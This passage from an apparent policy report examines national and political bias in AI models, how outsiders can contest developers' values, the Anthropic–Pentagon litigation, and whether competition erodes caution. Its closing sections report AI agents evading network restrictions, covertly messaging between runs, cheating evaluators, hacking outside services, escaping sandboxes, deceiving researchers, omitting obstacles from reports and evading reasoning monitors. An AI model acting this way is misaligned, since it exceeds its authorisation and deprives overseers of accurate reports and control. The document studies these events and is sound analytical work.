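This change makes a model's values harder to contest. The teacher in Taipei knows that something is missing when a model refuses her question. If it instead gives her pupils a fluent account of "Taiwan Province", they may not realise there is anything to object to. A search for typical refusal phrases found only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

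The trend comes from one company, though, and the later models differ in size and design. Their answers are also about four times as long, which may leave more room for an official phrase. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged the answers. Even three human experts agreed only moderately about which answers used official framing, and each AI judge caught fewer than half of the cases that at least two of the experts identified. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

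Yang and colleagues have weaker evidence for differences between countries. The Chinese models used official framing 3.2 times as often as the other two when Claude was the judge, but only 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 was. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. However, it was concentrated on sensitive pictures, as one would expect from political control.

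The language of the question had a clearer effect than the developer's country. Asking in Chinese raised the rate of official framing in all nine models, including from 1.6% to 6.4% in the French and American ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The censored Chinese text that American developers train on may be part of the cause. Chinese speakers outside China, including in Taiwan, have the most reason to worry about this.

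### What post-training adds

Training text is only one possible source of national bias. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to isolate the effect of post-training by comparing seven models before and after it. They chose small open-weight models, four Chinese, two American and one French, because their developers had published both versions.

Bladon and Bent gave each model a description of a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers so that a tendency to pick the first option or the defender would not look like a bias towards China. Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Its bias was strongest in disputes with Japan and Western countries, and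 much weaker in those with Indonesia or Venezuela.

Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models toward China's side, but only Qwen ended up clearly on it. The other two moved a little and finished near neutral, while 01.AI's Yi moved against China. All three Western models also moved against China, so the shift matched the developer's side in six of seven cases. Seven tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave stronger support.

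The title therefore overstates the results. A model that looks neutral before post-training might also have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal. But Qwen, though trained largely on Chinese text, showed no preference for China until Alibaba post-trained it. For that model at least, post-training seems to have mattered more than the original text.

The Western models deserve the same suspicion as the Chinese ones. Post-training made Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 less favourable to China in disputes described only by the countries' names and a short account of events. A Chinese reader could reasonably call that American bias. It could arise without anyone ordering it, because raters in one country can share assumptions about foreign governments without noticing.

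### Ethics surveys

Post-training can give a model its developer's view of a border dispute, but in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found almost no sign that it also passes on a country's wider morality. They found this even though China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

Researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One was a questionnaire about moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how far actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. Each model answered in Chinese and in English, 20 times for each version of the survey. The researchers then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers resembled each person's,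 on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern.

All 20 models answered both the World Values Survey and the moral foundations questionnaire more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to American respondents exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by .30 on average. This gap was only .03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (about .285 versus .315), a reduction of roughly a tenth. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the developer's country had a detectable effect only when the researchers also told the models to answer as a Chinese or American person, and that effect was very small.

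The models' lean toward American answers came from particular questions. American respondents and the models, including the Chinese ones, found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than Chinese respondents did, and hitting children harder to justify. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were slightly more permissive than the American ones.

Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons because developers keep their training data secret. About half of the text on the web is in English. Chinese companies also use post-training methods that Americans developed, including training models to be "harmless", and the definition of harm may reflect American assumptions. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on American models' answers, as Anthropic alleged of three of them in February 2026, and those models may have picked up some values as well as skills.

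The newest models in this comparison were Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, both from 2025. Five of the 20 models refused to answer some of the World Values questions, so the main result for that survey rests on the other 15. More importantly, none of the 19 questions concerned governments or political rights, partly because the survey has no Chinese answers to some questions on those topics. The findings are therefore compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, since a model can share an average American's view of divorce and still refuse to help organise a petition in Shanghai.

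If Denmark wanted its own model, a Danish developer using the usual web text and post-training would probably produce one with much the same ethics as other developers' models. To give it distinctively Danish values, the developer would have to choose different text, raters or rules.

### The politics of American models

Many studies have found that chatbots lean left of centre, and concern about this led the Trump administration to order federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only models it considered ideologically neutral. Most of these studies used questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on a questionnaire and then on real decisions, and got different results.

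Barmettler gave 66 models from five countries the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who agree with them, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models, including the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were close together and left of the parliament's centre. The developer's country did not predict a model's position (p = .872; chance alone would usually produce a larger difference). Chinese and American models were about equally likely to support a minimum wage.

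Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when asked in German, so the main results cover the other eight. These models had agreed slightly more with the left-wing Social Democrats than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but in the referendums they agreed more with the Centre party, by 22 percentage points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

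Barmettler acknowledges that some of this change comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no answer. Even so, a left-wing answer to a general question is weak evidence of how a model will judge a particular law and its drawbacks. An official could cite the questionnaire to argue that American models are biased, while a company could cite the referendums to deny it.

American companies also differed from one another more than the two countries did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 98% of referendums and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 60%, the highest and lowest rates of the eight models. Many of the votes were years old, so GPT-5.4 may have scored so high partly because its training data included the results. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91% of those where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one,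 so its answers look more like a preference for the status quo than an ideology.

In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) also found that American models do not form a neat group. They asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of the user's "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour" without naming the language, so the models had to decide whom the user meant. Requests in Ukrainian usually produced a recipe in Russian, and Russian was the most common choice overall. The four Chinese models made very similar choices, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to Claude's or Gemini's. No model defaulted to its developer's language. Gorovaia and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and report no significance tests, so it is weak evidence on its own. It does fit the other evidence that models from different American companies behave differently.

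American companies' chatbots can also avoid political questions. Besides Gemini's refusals to vote, Barmettler cites a study in which Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Google may have been avoiding embarrassment rather than obeying anyone, but the effect on Russian speakers was the same.

### Grok in 2025

xAI was an American company throughout 2025, yet Grok's behaviour on political subjects changed abruptly several times. In February, users found that its hidden instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk owned xAI and was then working for Trump. The company said an employee had added the instruction without permission, and removed it.

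On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company started publishing the instructions and promised closer monitoring.

The worst episode came in July, after Musk had complained that Grok relied too heavily on mainstream media. xAI told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It said a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians.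 xAI changed its instructions again.

Nobody would have predicted this from studies of national differences. xAI's location and legal obligations had not changed in the week before 8 July, yet a few lines of text were enough to change how Grok spoke about Hitler. The Chinese models' refusals look far more stable, with the same general pattern appearing in tests from 2023 to 2026. That stability, though not a virtue, makes their behaviour on these subjects easier to predict than Grok's was.

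xAI, Grok's developer, responded to criticism within days, which supports the view that public pressure can work in an open society. The US government applied less pressure, and on 14 July the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for three competitors. A Turkish court, by contrast, ordered some of Grok's posts blocked because they had insulted President Erdoğan.

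People caught the May and July changes quickly because Grok posts many of its replies in public, where thousands of users can compare them. Most chatbots answer in private conversations, so a subtler change to one of these chatbots could go unnoticed for much longer.

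## Can outsiders inspect and change what developers build in?

Someone who suspects that a chatbot's private answers are slanted needs a law that makes the developer publish its rules, an official who can demand them, or an employee willing to talk. The United States, the European Union and China each provide some of these. But American laws on frontier developers mostly address catastrophes and don't cover how a model should describe Taiwan. China's rules cover values, mainly so that the state can enforce its own.

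### American disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risk and a report on every new frontier model it releases. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million.

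Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. Members of the public can report them too, but the state exempts the reports from its public records law. The law defines these incidents narrowly. An agent breaking into a website without injuring anyone generally counts only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the Medicare breach to California.

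New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also focuses on safety procedures, tests and incidents.

None of this helps someone who thinks ChatGPT treats Taiwan unfairly. Even SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. It would not protect an engineer who revealed that a manager had ordered a model to be slanted towards one political party. Another California law, AB 2013, is more relevant to values because it makes developers post a summary of their training data, but they can still keep their instructions to raters secret.

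### Reporters, investigators and courts

The press has sometimes forced changes that no law required. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within a week OpenAI said it would release them from the promise, which made it easier for former staff to talk.

One company's disclosure can also lead to another's. After OpenAI revealed what its agents had done in July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Outsiders learned of these cases because Anthropic chose to look for them and disclose them.

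American officials can demand more. The Federal Trade Commission can require a company's internal documents without first accusing it of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Britain and California opened investigations in January 2026 after Grok made sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request. By the middle of that month, X had announced restrictions on the feature.

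Officials have much less power over a model's political answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with a social network's choice of posts just to make the selection more balanced. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers get the same protection. If so, that protection would prevent a hostile government from rewriting Claude's account of an election, but it would also prevent voters from getting a law against an account they thought unfair.

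Laura MacCleery, who has spent 25 years working on consumer safeguards, thinks American democracy is failing at this anyway. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), she reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI law, which lost its duty of care and its ban on algorithmic discrimination. She also criticises a White House plan of March 2026 that asked Congress to override state AI laws and create no new regulator. She concludes that America has lost its democratic advantage, partly because the government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. That was too strong even when she wrote it, since SB 53 was in force, and a federal judge later ruled for Anthropic. But an appeals court has since upheld another of the government's actions against the company.

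### Europe's reach over foreign developers

The European Commission has stronger formal powers over these models than any American state. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or hire independent experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

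Some of the duties relate to values. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A Taiwanese reader could check the list for newspapers from both sides of the Taiwan Strait. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

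A voluntary code of practice goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models agree to tell the Commission which principles each model should follow, which topics it should refuse and what its standing instructions are. This is close to what someone would need to contest a model's values. But the information goes to officials, who must protect trade secrets, and the public sees it only if the developer publishes it.

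Ordinary Europeans have few powers here. A company that builds on a model can file a formal complaint with the Commission. An individual can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission supervises the models themselves. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not fill this gap. Marciniak points out that it binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but does not make every private business decision open to a legal claim. Marciniak adds that decisions are harder to contest when different companies along a chain of contracts hold the data, the documents and the expertise. A traveller who disputes what an airline's assistant said about Taiwan would face this problem.

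The Commission has had its new powers for only a few months, so it is not yet clear how it would use them against an American company if Washington objected. European data protection law has a longer record. In March 2023 the regulator in Italy, which had no frontier developer of its own, ordered San Francisco-based OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks and returned after OpenAI added an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

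### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, give officials considerable power to inspect how values get into a model. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can also make the company explain where its training data came from and what rules its labellers followed. California's officials have no comparable routine power to ask about labelling.

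A technical standard from 2024 set numerical thresholds for some of these duties. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample. The second requirement gives companies some reason not to build models that refuse everything, although the companies write their own questions.

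The public can see a list of registered services, but not the questions or the results. Users have a right to complain to the company and to the authorities. A user could complain that a model had insulted a national hero or revealed her phone number, but it would be useless to complain that the model will not discuss the Tiananmen massacre, because the authorities want it to refuse.

Private parties in China can get a court to make a developer change what a model produces, but they have no comparable way to challenge political censorship. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to stop its AI service from generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and to pay the rights holder 10,000 yuan.

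| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Safety plans and model reports from the largest developers; court records; press reports | Summaries of training data | A list of registered services |
| Who can ask for more | Attorneys general, federal agencies, Congress and courts | The Commission, including from foreign developers | Regulators |
| What an ordinary person can change | Some conduct, by suing over harms such as injury or copyright | Use of personal data; otherwise little without a regulator's help | Some outputs, by suing over copyright; nothing the state wants censored |
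| Who can change political answers | Mostly the developer, although the government can refuse to buy | Mostly the developer, unless the Commission finds a breach of the Act | The developer and the state |

These legal differences do not predict how much a developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard led from Stanford, rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, compute and the use of their models. The average was about 40 in December 2025, compared with 58 in 2024, although the questions and the companies had changed. Two American companies, IBM and xAI, scored 95 and 14. DeepSeek's 32 was close to OpenAI's 35, while Mistral, which is French, scored 18.

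Open weights also allow some scrutiny that no disclosure law provides. Anyone can repeat Bladon and Bent's comparison of Qwen before and after post-training, but outside researchers cannot do this with GPT-5.5 or Claude, even though their developers publish long accounts of how the models should behave.

### Published rules and public input

Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, explains at length how Claude should weigh honesty, helpfulness and possible harm. OpenAI publishes successive versions of its Model Spec, so readers can see how the wording of a rule has changed. No American law required either company to publish this much. But Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so the public may not know what values those models have.

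Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. Rosenbacke and colleagues list four of its constraints: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its own scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. All four concern control of the model, and few people would object to them. Political questions would be a harder test of the consultation. Commenters would also need to know which objections Microsoft accepted and why it rejected the others.

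Public input has changed a rule at least once. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. OpenAI also changed passages of its Model Spec after its 2025 survey.

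Those changes are real, but Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a company running such an exercise can leave contentious subjects off the agenda, particularly if they threaten its commercial aims. They also distinguish the public interest from what the majority prefers. For example, everyone may have an interest in speaking their own language, but most people will not notice a threat to a language that few people speak.

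A global survey can serve a small group badly. Taiwan has about 0.3% of the world's population, so a perfectly representative panel of 1,000 people would include three from Taiwan. If the other 997 preferred a neutral-sounding answer about the island's status, the developer could truthfully report overwhelming support for it, even though the teacher in Taipei would still have a serious objection.

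Cohen and Suzor think people need to be able to challenge decisions outside such exercises. That takes an ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from outside the company. Chatbot users have trouble with all three. They talk to the model in private, so they may never learn that thousands of others have the same complaint. The company writes the rule, applies it and hears any objection. Outsiders can test the model's answers, but the company holds the evidence of why the model gives them.

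Organised outsiders with some bargaining power are better able to change what developers build in. Researchers got Anthropic to withdraw its policy of quietly degrading answers, as Konwinski described, and they could embarrass the company in a way that a teacher cannot. Publicity can therefore change a rule quickly, but it works less well when a complaint doesn't interest reporters or when nobody notices what a developer has changed.

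### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded at a developer could see what its published documents leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

Employee-level access for evaluators could include the instructions to raters and the internal arguments over a disputed rule. But Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. An evaluator who found an instruction to go easy on a friendly government might have no mandate to investigate it and no permission to publish it.

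Evaluators also have a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators whom the company neither pays nor controls, even if they work in its building. American bank supervision is a partial model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest national banks and covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises. A bank cannot pick a more lenient examiner, and the agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice.

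The two companies have promised evaluators access but not the power to stop a release. An evaluator who objects could still warn the board, or the public if her contract allows it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and what they said. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. If developers kept such records for decisions about values, the teacher in Taipei could learn whether anyone at OpenAI had questioned the rule on disputed territories and who had decided to keep it, but she still could not change it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that naming the decision-maker is only for show if the record can never lead to consequences.

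### The neutrality order

The US government has tried to influence the values built into AI models through what it buys. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a developer can comply partly by disclosing its choices. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to get documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

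That makes the order one of the few American measures that require disclosure about values, though the disclosures go to government buyers. An agency that finds a breach can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

The order is also politically slanted, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour but names no conservative equivalent. A fair official would struggle to apply even a neutral order, because in Barmettler's tests the same models showed different politics when they answered a questionnaire than when they voted on laws.

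China's rules cover every generative AI service offered to the mainland public, whereas under Trump's order an American company can still sell a noncompliant model to anyone except the federal government. The next president can also repeal the order. But a company might find it cheaper to train one model that complies than to maintain two, and the government's preferences would then affect everyone who used that model.

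It is hard to tell whether this has happened. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness, along with the code so that others could repeat it. The order may have encouraged this, but the company says it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses was much more hostile. Anthropic's usage policy let the Department of War use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither enforce these contractual limits by technical means nor directly see how the military used the model.

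The court's account also shows that an important customer can easily get a restriction changed when nobody objects. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible. When the two sides met on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called these concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department.

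Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

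Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government had backed away from the memo's central claim, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivering them. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin made an earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short stay.

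The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the outcome turned on the wording of the two laws:

| | Law in the California case | Law in the Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
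| Does the company need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and the court's majority held that this counts as manipulating the product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

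The majority's view makes some practical sense. A commander whose software refuses an order in the middle of an operation has the same problem whatever the developer's motives. But every developer trains its models to refuse some things, so on this reading almost any embedded value could make the supplier a risk. The National Law Review article points out that the reasoning could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

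Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could go further. That matters a great deal to a company considering whether to refuse. A company that acts on its principles can expect to lose a contract sometimes, but it loses much more if every defence contractor also has to remove the company's products from their military work.

The dispute was still going on in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*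 (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Other parts of the government kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, and an Energy Department official said "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic and the government were in tune. The next day a senior Pentagon official posted that the company was still a designated risk. Different parts of an elected government can therefore put conflicting pressure on a developer's values, and it isn't obvious which of them represents the voters.

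Anthropic kept both of its limits. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Critics said the contract was too loose, and within days OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. In that case, public objections changed the terms on which the military could use a frontier model.

The lawsuits also made public far more about the negotiations than any disclosure law would have. The court record includes three months of emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official, with draft contract language. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer suing the People's Liberation Army over such a limit, let alone winning in one of two courts. On this evidence, a developer in a democracy has a much better chance of contesting what its government wants from a model than one in China.

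The public's chances are not as good. Ordinary Americans had the main interest in the surveillance limit, but they had no direct part in the case and could only try to file supporting briefs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The court turned down a one-page brief from an individual. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law on AI surveillance, and voters could then hold legislators responsible for the limit.

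Challenging the government in court was also slow. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict and thought the financial harm to one company was relatively contained. Anthropic could survive the wait, and the court's majority later noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms long before any court ruled.

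## Does competition make developers less careful, and does a lead buy caution?

Anthropic could sue its own government, but no court will protect a developer from a rival that releases models faster. People who oppose racing expect this pressure to make companies cut precautions. Amodei expects a company or country with a lead to use some of the extra time for safety. By late 2026, developers had rewritten their safety policies, shortened tests, paused training and, in one case, scrapped a model shortly before its planned release. These actions provide considerable evidence for testing both predictions.

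### Safety policies that mention rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development".

Anthropic's new policy is strong evidence that competition weakens caution, at least on paper, because it makes rivals' progress part of the test for pausing. Amodei's supporters can also cite it, since it leaves room for a pause when the company is well ahead. But the top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands about every seven weeks, so Anthropic may rarely have a lead it considers significant.

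The old promise may have been less useful than it sounded. A company that stopped alone would do little to reduce the danger in Gan's model, and it could lose customers and staff to firms it thought less careful. These are reasonable arguments for changing the policy, but every other developer can make them too.

OpenAI had already allowed for something similar. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions offer some protection, but if the rival kept loosening its safeguards, OpenAI could keep loosening its own without breaking its policy.

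Testing periods also got shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible for abilities a computer can score, but less plausible for abilities nobody has thought to test for.

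### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The best-documented restraint came from the same company a year later, after its agents had attacked outside services. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

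Early tests also suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these two developments as the company's reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

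Much of OpenAI's research continued while its largest training run was on hold, so it is hard to describe the company as having stopped. Smaller training runs continued, and in mid-August its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them. The number of experiments doesn't show how much computing power they used, however, and pausing the largest run may have freed some chips.

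OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. It had trained the model in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Less than three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

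That was a good use of 11 days, and it supports Amodei's belief that extra time can improve safety. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

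OpenAI still launched new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week as the September pause (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without*).

### The model OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release because the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

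The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned date.

It is unclear how far OpenAI had solved the problem by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section on "blocker deception". Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell how much the next model improved on it.

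Mowshowitz is also unimpressed by the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. In some tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

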